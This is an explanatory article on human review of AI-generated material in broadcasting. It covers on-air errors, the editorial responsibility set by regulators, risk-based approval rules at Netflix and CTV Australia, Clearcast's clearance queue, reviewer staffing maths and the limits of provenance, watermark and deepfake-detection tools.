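# Human review of AI-generated broadcast content

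## AI-generated material on air and the people who answer for it

In human review of AI-generated broadcast content, a person examines material made or altered by a generative AI system before a broadcaster airs it. Such systems produce video, images, sound and text from written instructions or existing recordings. "Generated material" means anything they have made or substantially altered, whether it appears on television, on radio or on a broadcaster's website, app or on-demand service. *Synthetic media (including deepfakes) in broadcast programming*, a note that Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, sent to its licensees in April 2023, uses "synthetic media" in much the same sense. Ofcom saw a benefit in letting programme-makers show things that were difficult or impossible to show with traditional methods, but warned that audiences might mistake a realistic fake of a real person for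 the truth.

### What reaches the air

Broadcasters have made some plain errors with AI-generated illustrative footage. In March 2025 the Taiwanese channel Minshi News ran AI-generated pictures in a report on the Myanmar earthquake, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Footage Error in Myanmar Earthquake News* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor. The network removed the footage and apologised. In February 2026 Germany's ZDF aired a clip that still carried the watermark of the video generator Sora, eNCA (2026) reported. In April 2026 the Brazilian SBT programme *Se Liga Brasil* showed a generated image as real news about alleged misogyny at a São Paulo petrol station, and SBT admitted the error, according to the OECD's *Brazilian TV Airs AI-Generated Fake News Image, Spreads Misinformation* (2026).

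Reconstructions stage an event that no camera recorded. Channel 4, a British public service broadcaster, has tested AI reconstructions for programme formats such as *The Honesty Box* and has tried using AI to disguise anonymous interviewees, according to TVBEurope's *Channel 4 sets out AI guidelines*.

The best-known British case of a synthetic presenter and voice also came from Channel 4. In October 2025 its current affairs series *Dispatches* investigated how automation is changing workplaces, with a presenter called Aisha Gaban. At the end she told viewers, "I don't exist; I wasn't on location reporting this story." RTÉ covered the programme under the headline *Channel 4's Dispatches claims to be first British programme to use AI*.

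Translation and subtitles attract less attention but probably account for much of the daily use. In its 2025 AI strategy, Ofcom listed real-time captions, translation into several languages, automated dubbing and audio description among broadcasters' uses. The BBC uses AI tools to translate reporting across its language services and has published AI-assisted live text commentaries on its sport app. Journalists check both the translations and the commentaries, according to IBC, a trade outlet for broadcasting technology.

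The current evidence on graphics and scripts is more general. DTG's *AI and the Future Television Ecosystem* (2026) summarises a March 2026 workshop where broadcasters, vendors and device makers described tools that write scripts, draw storyboards and assemble rough edits, mostly so that a team can try out ideas before anyone commissions a programme. They also described systems that replace faces, reconstruct scenes and generate backgrounds that, unlike storyboards, reach viewers.

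Channel 4 uses Adobe's AI to create its own marketing material and produce it in many versions, TVBEurope reported. Participants at the DTG workshop saw commercials that adapt to each audience's response as a longer-term possibility.

### What British producers hope for and fear

The extent of these uses in Britain is harder to establish. Ofcom (2026) tried to find out in a broadcasting case study for its June 2026 AI strategy. Its researchers engaged with entrepreneurs, traditional studios and "AI-native" production houses, and mapped where people in the sector use AI to make programmes, where they do not yet, and what holds them back. The published case study gives conclusions but no counts, so it is a better guide to the sector's mood than to how many minutes of AI-generated material are broadcast each week.

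The hoped-for benefits are efficiency, new ways of working and new revenue. Ofcom found that the obstacles are uncertainty over copyright, gaps in skills and education, risk to reputation, and the technical limits of the tools. It also named dangers for audiences and services: misuse, loss of trust in content, especially news, and difficulties with compliance and safeguarding in live programmes. Ofcom is now building a shared evidence base for the industry, which may eventually lead to standards.

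Two of these worries directly concern review. Producers who fear for the company's reputation have their own reason to want a second person to check the material, whatever the regulator requires. Live broadcasting, however, leaves no time for that check. The workshop participants also worried that organisations may produce AI-assisted material faster than their staff can evaluate it. DTG concluded that staff need training both to review quickly and to recognise good quality.

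Other fears in the sector have little to do with what a reviewer could catch. In 2025, the BFI, Britain's national film body, and the research programme CoSTAR reported on concerns about creative control, lost jobs and biased data. Late that year, CoSTAR Foresight Lab's *AI in the Screen Sector* described a checklist for producers that covers both kinds of concern. Its questions include whether the team has avoided AI elements that could mislead viewers and how automation affects junior roles.

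### Made in the building, or sent in

The same ten-second clip of a collapsing tower block could be a legitimate effect in a drama or a serious error in a news bulletin. Where the clip came from strongly affects what a reviewer has to find out.

When a broadcaster generates material itself, someone on staff knows that it is artificial. The reviewer can ask that person what prompt and what real pictures or recordings went into the system. The remaining questions are editorial: whether the scene is accurate, whether it is fair to the people it depicts, and whether viewers need to be told that it is artificial. EU law adds its own labelling duties.

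When a clip comes from social media, the newsroom may not know how it was made, so the reviewer has to establish whether the event happened before asking whether the pictures are fair. Ofcom's 2023 note listed authenticating online footage as a challenge for broadcast journalists. Ofcom's 2026 strategy reports that 22% of UK internet users say they have come across fake or deceptive images or videos online. After the Minshi News error, Taiwan's National Communications Commission called for stricter verification of sources. That is the right remedy for clips from outside the newsroom, but it would not help with a misleading reconstruction that the broadcaster had made itself.

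News agencies normally check their pictures before distributing them, and newsrooms that use the pictures rely on those checks. A fake that gets past an agency can therefore reach many broadcasters at once.

Broadcasters rely on disclosure and contracts when production companies deliver finished programmes. The BBC has added a box on generative AI to the specification form that producers fill in when they win a commission. The producer and commissioner then discuss any proposed use, and the commissioner consults internal teams, according to Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance*. Sky (2025) contractually requires its producers to obey the law and expects the programmes they deliver to follow Ofcom's rules. Both arrangements depend on producers being candid. A form filled in at commissioning records what a producer plans to do. If an editor generates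 a shot months later to cover a gap in the film, the broadcaster learns of it only if somebody reports it or spots it.

### The chain before AI

Broadcasters checked their output long before generative AI, and they have mostly added the new reviews to their existing process. In a newsroom, a reporter or producer gathers the material and assembles the item. A programme editor decides whether it runs and in what form, and consults a lawyer or compliance adviser if it carries legal or regulatory risk. The item then goes to transmission, the technical operation that plays it out. The whole process can take minutes for a bulletin but takes months for a documentary.

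Channel 4's *Working with Legal & Compliance* requires independent production companies making commissioned programmes to seek advice from the channel's lawyers at all relevant points. The commissioning editor oversees the programme for the channel and refers hard cases up through the commissioning heads and the Chief Content Officer, and as a last resort to the Chief Executive. Channel 4's "cardinal principle" is that lawyers and compliance advisers "advise" and commissioning editors "decide". The editor's duty also covers repeats and programmes commissioned by predecessors, so a decision to air a programme is not final.

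Scrutiny varies along this chain. According to Channel 4's *Producers Handbook*, a programme lawyer must ordinarily view and approve every trail, while lawyers normally clear press releases and must do so when the programme is contentious. Much other material reaches a lawyer because someone further down the chain noticed a problem and referred it up. That worked tolerably well when the person referring an item could usually say who had filmed it and where. An AI-generated picture may have no such history and may give the producer no reason to suspect it.

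### Why the broadcaster answers for it

Editorial responsibility means effective control over what a service publishes and the duty to answer for it. In European audiovisual law, that control is over the choice of programmes and their arrangement in a schedule or catalogue. It need not extend to the content of each programme, as the European Audiovisual Observatory explained in an account of the UK's on-demand rules. Under those rules, only one person can hold editorial responsibility for a service.

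British broadcast licensing rests on the same idea. Ofcom's *Notice of revocation of Licence Number TLCS000575 held by Star China Media* restates the rule that the licence must belong to whoever has general control over which programmes the service includes. Ofcom's *Decision* (2021) records that it revoked the licence for CGTN, a Chinese international news channel, after finding that the company holding the licence did not have editorial responsibility for the channel's output.

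A licensee also cannot delegate its responsibility for compliance. Under older Ofcom guidance, the licence holder remains responsible even when a third party carries out the daily checks on individual programmes. Channel 4 wrote in response to an Ofcom consultation that it could not hand its licence responsibilities to its producers and would not wish to. If a contractor with its own staff and lawyers cannot relieve the broadcaster of this responsibility, it is hard to see how software could.

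Ofcom has applied this to AI without writing a new code. In a 2023 note, it reminded licensees of their "ongoing responsibility", pointed to existing rules on harm and offence, due accuracy in news, fairness and privacy, and advised them to consider whether their compliance processes needed to change. Its 2026 strategy describes regulation as "broadly technology-neutral", meaning that Ofcom looks at the outcome for audiences and companies may deploy AI without its approval if they are confident they can do so responsibly. In *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, IPSO, which regulates much of the British press, takes the same position on newspapers. A broadcaster that commits a serious or repeated breach can be fined or lose its licence.

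### Review before air, monitoring after

Human-in-the-loop review is a procedure in which an item cannot air until a person has examined it and approved, changed or rejected it. If items still air when no reviewer is available, the broadcaster is using some other arrangement, even if its policy mentions human reviewers.

Monitoring after release is the most common of those other arrangements. Staff, viewers or a regulator watch what has gone out, and the broadcaster corrects it, apologises or takes it down. Ofcom's *Compliance checklist for TV broadcast content* covers duties before and after broadcast. Licensees must have adequate compliance procedures and must keep recordings of what they air, which Ofcom can request when it investigates a complaint. Ofcom itself acts mostly after broadcast. Minshi News's prompt removal of its earthquake footage was an example of monitoring after release,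 and it could not help people who had already watched the report.

"Human oversight", the phrase that broadcasters' policies favour, can mean either thing. The BBC's 2025 editorial guidelines are fairly specific, requiring both human oversight and editorial approval for any product that uses AI, according to Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*. Channel 4 (2025) promises not to replace human judgement with AI in its journalism, but this principle leaves open who reviews which item and when. Channel 4 has also tested a tool that automatically scans footage and flags possible compliance issues. Such a tool can support a human review, but flagging issues does not amount to approving the footage.

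### Faults, misses and false alarms

A fault is anything in an item that should have stopped it from airing in that form, such as a scene that never happened, an unfair depiction of a real person, or a missing label. A reviewer can err by passing a faulty item (a miss) or flagging a sound one (a false alarm). How much trouble each error causes depends on the base rate, the share of items awaiting review that are faulty.

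Suppose a reviewer stops eight of every ten faulty items and wrongly stops one of every ten sound items. The table shows the results for two invented workloads, each with ten faulty items.

| | 200 items (base rate 5%) | 2,000 items (base rate 0.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items stopped | 8 | 8 |
| Misses | 2 | 2 |
| False alarms | 19 | 199 |
| Share of stopped items that are really faulty | 30% | 4% |

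The reviewer is equally skilled in both columns, and two faulty items reach the audience in each. In the smaller workload, nearly a third of the items the reviewer stops are faulty, compared with only about one in 26 in the larger workload. An editor on deadline who overrules the reviewer in the larger workload will therefore nearly always be right, but will occasionally put a fake on air.

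## How a review queue works

A review queue is the list of items waiting for a reviewer, together with the rules that decide who sees which item and when. Those rules can matter as much as the reviewer's skill. A picture editor who would catch a badly generated street scene on a quiet morning may approve it if it arrives four minutes before the programme starts with no history attached.

In an invented example, a producer is making a documentary about a flood in a market town. She has no footage of the night the river burst its banks, so she generates a twelve-second shot of the high street under water. Someone with the right knowledge has to judge the shot before it can air, and nobody may alter it between that decision and transmission.

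### What the producer sends in

A reviewer can rarely tell from a finished shot how it was made, so the producer has to submit its source, tool, prompt and intended use with the file. The source is any real photograph or recording fed into the tool, which the reviewer can compare with the generated shot. The reviewer uses the tool's name and version to check whether the company has approved it, because some tools keep or train on whatever users upload. The prompt can reveal an exaggeration. If the producer asked for cars floating past the church but witnesses remember water up to their ankles, the reviewer can find the fault before watching the shot. The intended use determines how serious that fault is, because viewers will take the shot more literally under narration about what residents saw than behind the opening titles.

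Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, took part in a trial of a detailed version of this record. *Human-AI Collaboration Mechanism Study on AIGC Assisted Image Production for Special Coverage* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an image pipeline built around the agency's promotional project for the Paris Olympics. Each prompt had slots for a cited source, the time and place, the task, and the elements the picture had to contain. Each image had a record of the platform and version, the add-on models that shaped its style, the prompts, and the filters it went through. Editors set the criteria, approved the prompts and chose among the results, so the agency could trace a fault to a particular step and approver.

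The 102 people who rated six of the finished images gave them average scores between 4.46 and 4.82 out of 5 for consistency, cultural fit and suitability for journalism. But they saw no images made without the pipeline for comparison, and the ratings do not show whether the archived records helped an editor find a fault. There are strong reasons to keep such records, but they come more from common sense than from this experiment.

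Broadcasters ask about AI use at different stages. The BBC asks about generative AI on a form when it commissions a programme. CTV Australia (2026), which sets policy for the community television stations C31 Melbourne and C44 Adelaide and the CTV+ service, asks when the producer submits the finished programme. Producers must then disclose the nature and extent of any generated video, sound, images, text or music, however small the amount. Transcription and spellchecking are exempt. Asking at submission catches generated shots that an editor added late, but by then the production money has been spent.

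The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reviews advertisements before they are made. Advertisers submit a script, a storyboard and evidence for their claims, and RTÉ (2026) forbids them to begin production until they have written approval. This keeps advertisers from filming something that cannot air. The benefit is smaller for generated material, because a producer who can make a shot in minutes has less reason to wait for approval.

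### Sorting items by risk

The next step is to assign the item to a risk class, which determines how much scrutiny it gets. Most schemes allow staff to go ahead with some uses, require approval for others and forbid the rest. Sorting saves time because reviewers don't have to examine every mood board and subtitle file, which leaves them more attention for riskier items.

Netflix published one of the more detailed sets of rules in the summer of 2025, for the production companies and effects vendors that make its programmes. Partners must tell their Netflix contact about any intended use of generative AI. They then check the plan against five principles, which TV Technology's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production* quotes in full:

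1. The output does not copy identifiable features of material that the production does not own.
2. The tool does not store, reuse or train on the production's data.
3. The work takes place in a secure company environment where possible.
4. The generated material is temporary and stays out of the finished programme.
5. The tool does not replace or create performances, or work covered by union agreements, without consent.

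If the partner can confirm all five principles, telling Netflix may be enough. If the answer to any of them is "no" or "unsure", the plan goes to the Netflix contact, who may require written approval. Most cases depend on the fourth principle. Our producer could generate ten flooded streets to show her director what she had in mind, but she would have to refer any she wanted to use in the film.

Some uses always need written approval, including generating main characters or settings central to the story and altering an actor's lips to match new dialogue. One of Netflix's examples is a second killer doll for *Squid Game*. Netflix also warns partners against material that viewers could mistake for real events, such as a fake news segment in which a real journalist delivers an invented statement, even if it only plays in the background of a scene. Broadcast reported that when a vendor uses several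 tools in sequence, the rules apply at every step.

The guidance is less clear about small background items. The summary by Cartoon Brew, an animation news site, lists generated signs and posters as low-risk, but also lists any generated prop or background art that appears on screen as always needing written approval. Under the softer wording of Netflix's own table of cases, reproduced by the blog IP Carrier (2025), partners should use their judgement about incidental items and escalate those relevant to the story. According to TVBEurope's *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators*, partners should flag, early in production, all generated material that appears on screen. A cautious partner would report every poster and let Netflix decide which ones need approval, but a busy one will decide alone and may not notice that a face on a poster resembles a real person.

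Many uses of generative AI may now need approval. Netflix has said that productions used it on around 300 of its titles in the first part of 2026, mostly in post-production (Lang, *Netflix Says GenAI Was Used On Around 300 Titles In 2026*, July 2026). A programme gets its finished shots in post-production, so many of these uses probably failed the fourth principle and needed review by a person at Netflix.

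### Forbidding a class outright

By contrast, CTV Australia's stations do not accept generative AI by default as a means of creating programme content. They ask whether the AI replaces a creative, performing or editorial role that a person would ordinarily fill, and whether it generates scenes or events that a viewer might reasonably take as real, performed or captured on camera. If either answer is yes, they reject the material unless the broadcaster has approved an exception.

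| | Netflix | CTV Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Mood boards and reference images, if the partner reports them | Supporting elements such as title sequences, subtitles and translations, if the producer discloses any generated content |
| Needs approval | Generated material in the finished programme; main characters; major changes to a performance | Experimental or analytical works about AI, which the stations will rarely approve |
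| Forbidden | Digital replicas of performers without documented consent | Generated stories, characters, performances and events outside the approved exceptions |

One argument for a ban is that even good reviewers miss some faults. If a kind of material has few good uses and one mistake could do serious harm, a broadcaster loses little by refusing all of it. A ban is also easier to apply under pressure. The reviewer only has to establish that a crowd scene is AI-generated, not decide minutes before broadcast whether it represents the protest fairly. Producers also know what is banned before they spend any money.

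CTV Australia has another concern that better review could not resolve. Its stations exist partly to train presenters, technicians and storytellers, and even a flawless AI-generated presenter would take a trainee's place.

A ban does not do away with review, because someone still has to discover that the material is generated. It also gives producers a stronger motive to hide this than an approval scheme does, since disclosure means losing the shot rather than waiting for approval. A broad ban also excludes useful work, such as the AI disguises for anonymous interviewees that Channel 4 has tested, and allowing exceptions requires someone to judge what qualifies. CTV Australia, for example, will consider works that examine AI or experiment with it openly, but it decides case by case which projects qualify and warns producers that calling something an art project will not be enough. It keeps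 qualifying projects out of prime time and normally off CTV+.

A ban on a broadcaster's own use of AI also does not cover incoming material. Early guidance from AP, the American news agency, addressed the two separately: staff could experiment with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content, and they had to treat the output of any generative tool as unvetted source material.

On balance, bans suit narrow classes of content that staff can recognise easily and seldom need. Realistic generated pictures of current events in a news bulletin are the clearest candidate, and ZDF bans generated images in its news. The flood shot is a harder case because it has a legitimate purpose and its faults depend on detail and context, so a person needs to look at it.

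### Who decides, and what they can decide

The flood shot now needs a reviewer who knows what to look for. A picture editor can compare the street with photographs, but may not notice that a recognisable shopfront implies the owner ignored an evacuation order. A lawyer would notice that implication, but might miss that the shot shows the wrong church. Automated screening may already have flagged the file, but a person still has to decide what the flag means.

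Organisations divide this work in different ways. Under an older set of principles at ZDF, editors review, approve and publish all content made with generative AI except live subtitles. Australia's ABC is trialling AI tools that turn regional radio bulletins into online articles, and every article goes through several layers of human review, according to ABU's *ABC Expands AI Adoption with New Editorial Safeguards* (2026). At the BBC, thousands of people make editorial decisions on their own and turn to a central team when they need help. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, says in the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* that he wants to extend that model to AI. This arrangement keeps the central queue short, but the specialists see a difficult item only if someone less specialised has recognised that it is difficult.

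The reviewer can reach one of five decisions:

- **Pass.** The shot may air as submitted.
- **Pass with a label.** The shot may air only with a notice that it is a generated reconstruction. The notice then forms part of what the reviewer has approved.
- **Change.** The producer must lower the water or remove the shopfront, and the new version comes back for another look.
- **Refer upward.** The reviewer lacks the knowledge or authority to decide and sends the shot to a senior editor or a lawyer.
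- **Reject.** The shot may not air, and the producer needs something else to fill twelve seconds.

A pass ends the review, but a change sends the item through the queue a second time, and a referral works only if the senior person is available before the deadline. Rejection is hardest when the producer has nothing to fill the gap, because everyone involved then has a reason to find the shot acceptable. A broadcaster can reduce that pressure by asking for a fallback at intake, such as a still photograph or a longer cut of an interview.

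### Locking the approved version

The reviewer approves one particular file. Before transmission, an editor may crop the shot, a graphics operator may remove the label to make room for a caption, or the producer may generate the shot again at a higher resolution. Regenerating a shot is specific to generated material. The same prompt can produce a different picture each time, so the new shot may show something the reviewer never saw, such as a collapsed wall.

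To lock a version, the broadcaster gives the approved file its own identifier, stores a master copy that nobody can edit and records the decision against that identifier. The transmission system then accepts only approved files. Any alteration creates a new version, which starts without approval. A hash, a short code that software computes from a file's contents, can show whether even one frame has changed. But converting a file to the transmission format also changes the hash, so the system has to link each converted copy to its approved master.

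British television advertising already works much like this. Every finished advertisement carries a clock number, an identifier shown on a slate at the start of the file. Clearcast, the company that clears advertisements for the main commercial channels, gives final approval to this "clocked" version, and broadcasters can see its approval status in the same system. Without a locked version, it would be hard to show that an advertisement had been changed after approval.

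### Clearcast, a queue at national scale

Clearcast checks advertisements for ITV, Sky and Channel 4, which own and fund it. Their licences require that the advertisements they show do not mislead, harm or offend, and sharing Clearcast means that each broadcaster does not have to check them alone. Clearcast examines all kinds of advertisement, AI-generated or not, so it is a good guide to what reviewing every item before air involves.

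Clearcast's *Clearance Process* sets out up to three stages for an advertisement. The agency first uploads a script describing everything viewers will see and hear, with evidence for any claims. A Clearcast contact approves it or asks for changes, and may send advanced scientific claims to an outside consultant. The agency can then submit an optional rough cut, which the team watches at a daily viewing meeting to decide on any scheduling restrictions and check that the small print is legible. At the last stage, the agency uploads the clocked version. Software tests its duration and sound and looks for flashing images that could trigger epileptic seizures. The contact then checks it for compliance again.

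Clearcast considered over 26,000 scripts and over 103,000 filmed advertisements in 2025, according to its *About Clearance & Regulation*. That is roughly 500 submissions per working day. Clearcast's review of the previous year, *2024*, lists 26,041 scripts and 48,562 filmed advertisements, so the number of scripts barely changed while the number of films more than doubled. Clearcast adopted a new clearance system during 2024 and may now count versions differently, so reviewers do not necessarily have twice as much to watch.

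Clearcast aims to respond to 85% of scripts within three working days and 95% of filmed advertisements within two, according to its *Service Levels (SLAs) for Clearing Ads*. Complex scripts and those for heavily regulated products take longer, and long teleshopping items can take ten working days. Clearcast advises agencies to allow at least two weeks for the whole process. Before the August 2025 bank holiday, agencies also had to meet delivery deadlines after which some broadcasters added a surcharge, according to LBB's *Clearcast 2025 August Bank Holiday Copy and Delivery Deadlines*.

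Agencies that cannot wait can pay for a response within one working day, and the team sped up 5,133 clearances this way in 2024. When transmission is imminent, Clearcast can sell them provisional clearance, which lets the advertisement air while the full review continues. Clearcast's *Clearance FAQs* warns that provisional clearance involves fewer checks and that Clearcast can overturn it.

Few cleared advertisements are later found to break the rules. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which rules on complaints, published 21 rulings on television advertisements in 2025 and upheld complaints in 15, most often because the advertisement misled viewers. The ASA's *Consistency with Clearance Centres* puts that at 0.03% of the television advertisements Clearcast had seen in 2024. Radio has a similar record. Radiocentre, the industry body for commercial radio, reported six breaches against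 36,476 scripts that its clearance team reviewed in 2024. These figures are encouraging, but they are not miss rates because they exclude misleading advertisements that nobody complained about.

Clearcast uses AI cautiously. Its managing director, Sam Smith, wrote in December 2025 that the company was working with partners on tools to spot differences between versions and check that the evidence matches the claims. These tasks take time but little expertise. In *A Christmas Carol for TV Advertising*, Smith complained that software given only the advertising codes tends to report that an advertisement for alcohol contains alcohol. He said it took an expert to clear a whiskey commercial that featured animated beavers but had to avoid appealing to children.

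In September 2026 Clearcast launched an AI tool called iClear, which checks scripts, images and video against the advertising code for non-broadcast media and explains what might be wrong. Clearcast's staff review material through a companion service, allClear. Both services are for digital and other non-broadcast advertising, which the law does not require to be cleared before release. Television advertisements still go through the three stages.

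### How many reviewers a queue needs

Clearcast can take days to complete a review, but a newsroom often has only minutes. Suppose 20 generated items arrive each hour and each takes 12 minutes to review on average. That is 240 minutes of work per hour, exactly enough to keep four reviewers busy. Four reviewers would still be too few, because items arrive unevenly and time spent idle during a lull is lost. The reviewers would have no spare capacity to clear the backlog from busy periods, so the queue would keep growing.

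The standard way to estimate the wait is a model called M/M/c. It assumes that items arrive at random around a steady average, that review times vary widely (many short, a few very long) and that any of the *c* reviewers can take the next item in order. Let λ be the number of items arriving per hour, μ the number one reviewer can finish per hour, and *a* = λ/μ the workload measured in reviewers. The probability that an arriving item has to wait at all is

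C = [aᶜ/c! × c/(c − a)] ÷ [1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)! + aᶜ/c! × c/(c − a)]

and the average wait, in hours, is

W = C ÷ (cμ − λ)

Here λ is 20, μ is 5 and *a* is 4. With five reviewers, C is 42.7 ÷ 77, or 0.55, so a little over half of all items wait. Dividing 0.55 by the spare capacity of five items per hour gives an average wait of 0.11 hours, or about 7 minutes.

The last column of the table adds a deadline for items that arrive half an hour before transmission. These items need an average 12-minute review, so someone must start on them within 18 minutes.

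| Items per hour | Reviewers | Average wait | Share that start too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | grows without limit | nearly all, eventually |
| 20 | 5 | 7 minutes | 12% |
| 20 | 6 | under 2 minutes | 1% |
| 24 | 5 | 54 minutes | 67% |
| 24 | 6 | 5 minutes | 9% |

Five reviewers working without pausing can handle 25 items per hour. If volume rises 20%, to 24 items per hour, the wait becomes about eight times as long because the reviewers have almost no spare capacity left. Adding a sixth reviewer cuts the wait to 5 minutes.

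The model gives only a rough guide. The 54-minute figure is a long-run average that the queue would reach only if the extra volume lasted well beyond a single shift, so a busy hour or two would lengthen waits less. If all reviews took about the same time, waits would be roughly half as long. But waits grow when big stories make items arrive in clusters and when reviewers take breaks. Specialisation also lengthens waits. If the six reviewers in the third row split into two teams of three, each taking half of the items, the average wait rises from under 2 minutes to about 5, because one team may be idle while the other has a backlog.

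Broadcasts go out on schedule even when items are still waiting for review. When the average wait reaches 54 minutes, the newsroom can drop items, air them unreviewed or review them faster, and faster review is the least noticeable of the three. If the five reviewers cut their average time per item from 12 minutes to 11, the wait falls from 54 minutes to about 13. At 10 minutes per item, it falls below 6, which is shorter than before the volume rose.

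A manager who tracks only waiting times would then think the queue was healthy. But a reviewer might have used the missing two minutes to find a photograph of the real high street, and an approval looks the same in the log whether or not anyone found it. Clearcast's provisional clearance is explicitly a lighter check, and a full one follows. A newsroom could be similarly open by setting a minimum list of checks for each risk class and recording any that the reviewer skipped.

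Reviewing the most urgent items first shortens their wait, but it makes the others wait longer and leaves the average about the same. To shorten the queue without making reviews less thorough, a newsroom has to add reviewers or send them less work. The Indian news organisation Scroll limited how much AI-assisted work its staff have to review after they grew tired of checking it closely, the Reuters Institute reported.

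## What software can screen before a person looks

Automated screening reduces reviewers' work by checking items before a person sees them. The checks examine different things, so a fake that passes one may still fail another.

| Check | Input | Output | Usual way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance metadata | The signed record attached to a file | Who signed it, which tools they used, and whether the file has changed since | The record is missing, or the signer entered false information |
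| Watermark detection | Pixels or sound | A probable match with a hidden mark | An edit has erased the mark, or the generator never added one |
| Synthetic-media classifier | Pixels or sound | A score for how likely the material is to be generated | Fakes from new generators, or in poor copies, get low scores |
| Matching against known footage | A fingerprint of the clip | Similar clips in a database | The original is not in the database, or unrelated pictures match |
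| Language or vision model | The item, its script and the editorial rules | A list of possible breaches, with reasons | The answer depends on context that the model lacks |

### Provenance metadata

The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes the BBC, Adobe, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A camera, editing program or AI generator that follows the standard attaches a cryptographically signed manifest to each file. The manifest records how the tool made the file, including any use of AI, and contains a hash of the content. Under the technical specification, *Content Credentials*, later tools keep this history and add a record of their own changes. Screening software checks the signature and recomputes the hash, which shows whether anyone has altered the file since the last signature.

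France Télévisions signs its daily news broadcast this way, according to *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) by IPTC, the body that sets metadata standards for the news industry. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft attach manifests to material their AI tools generate, so a broadcaster could often confirm within seconds that the flood shot came from the tool the producer named. C2PA added support for live video in version 2.3 of the standard, but in July 2026 IPTC knew of no service using it in production.

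When software checks a signature, it reads what the signer declared and does not look for signs of AI in the picture. Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that valid provenance does not prove that the content is true. Someone can add a manifest with false information to an old file, or sign another person's genuine photograph as synthetic. The software also needs a current list of trusted signers. C2PA froze its older list on 1 January 2026, so a newsroom that still relies on that list will not recognise newer signers.

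Missing manifests are a bigger problem for newsrooms. IPTC describes the metadata as removable by design, because many legitimate tools discard it. A screenshot loses it, and some social media sites strip it when a user uploads a file. An eyewitness clip without a manifest could therefore be a fake or an ordinary phone video that lost its manifest before it reached the newsroom. A newsroom that treated every missing manifest as suspicious would probably flag most of the footage its viewers send in.

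### Watermarks

A hidden watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, not the metadata, so it can survive a screenshot. The generator embeds a pattern too subtle for people to notice, and a matching decoder checks for it. The watermark usually holds little information, but an identification number is enough for software to retrieve a lost manifest from a database.

A watermark decoder estimates the probability that a mark is present, so it sometimes misses a mark or detects one that isn't there. Many companies also keep their decoders private, because attackers can use one to work out how to remove or forge the mark. A newsroom may therefore be unable to check for the watermark used in the material it is reviewing.

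Ofcom tested openly available watermarking tools and found that basic edits could often remove the watermarks, according to its *How can tech firms help users spot deepfakes?* (2025). Its discussion paper *Deepfake Defences 2* (2025), aimed mainly at online platforms, draws on these tests. Proprietary watermarks may be harder to remove, but Young and colleagues cite research in which watermarks were removed from images and audio with little loss of quality.

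A watermark is thus fairly strong evidence that a particular tool made the material, but the lack of one is weak evidence either way. More material should carry marks in future, because AI companies that sign the EU's June 2026 code of practice commit to marking what their systems generate and to offering detection tools with understandable results (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Hoaxers can still use tools from companies that have not signed.

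Visible marks are easier to check. Software that searched for the logos of common generators might have caught the clip that ZDF aired with Sora's watermark still on it. It would have missed the clip if someone had cropped the logo out.

Combining methods helps only somewhat. The Decoder reported that Young and colleagues modelled 60 combinations of metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, and only 20 gave results they considered highly reliable. Those 20 required either a valid manifest that matched the content or a watermark that led to one. The researchers recommend leaving weaker signals to forensic specialists. A newsroom could similarly use software to record valid manifests and send everything doubtful to a journalist trained in verification.

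### Classifiers on real fakes

Classifiers are attractive for screening footage from outside the newsroom because they need no cooperation from whoever made the fake. Developers train a classifier on real and generated examples, and it returns a score for each new item. Classifiers have long performed well on fakes like those in their training data and much worse on others. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that, on fakes shared on social media in 2024, open-source detectors lost about half of their measured performance and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy.

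Both generators and detectors have changed since then. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, many of them as supposed evidence of public events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. People checked the evidence for every label. The researchers then tested 24 detectors, including general-purpose AI models that accept both images and text.

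| Type of detector | Fakes flagged | Genuine photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ten visual detectors | 28% | 12% |
| Six image-and-text models built for forensics | 39% | 18% |
| Eight general-purpose models | 52% | 6% |

The best performer, Gemini-3.8-Flash, flagged 60% of the fakes and fewer than 2% of the genuine photographs. The general-purpose models might do better in a newsroom, since Yu and colleagues gave them only the image and switched extended reasoning off or kept it low. Running many detectors at once would not have solved the problem, because at least three-quarters of the 24 missed the same 222 fakes. Combining two detectors so that either could flag an image also produced more false alarms.

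The latest video results are worse, although the researchers made the fakes themselves. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used video generators to continue the first frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other major events. When they set seven conventional detectors to flag 5% of the real clips, the detectors caught on average only 3% to 8% of the fakes, depending on the generator, which is about as many as picking clips at random would have caught.

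Gemini 3.1 Pro did somewhat better, with a balanced accuracy of about 63%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real clips accepted, so guessing scores 50%. Another detector, Skyra, scored above 70% on the fakes that had fooled five human reviewers. Its score fell to 54% when the researchers replaced the time labels in its prompt with frame numbers, so most of its apparent skill depended little on the pictures.

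Liang and colleagues also imitated what happens to a clip as it spreads online by compressing the videos again, halving their resolution, lowering the frame rate and adding a fake news logo. Detectors specially trained for generated video flagged an average of 46% of the fakes before these changes and 1.4% after them. A newsroom should therefore try to run detectors on the original file rather than on a copy that has passed through several accounts.

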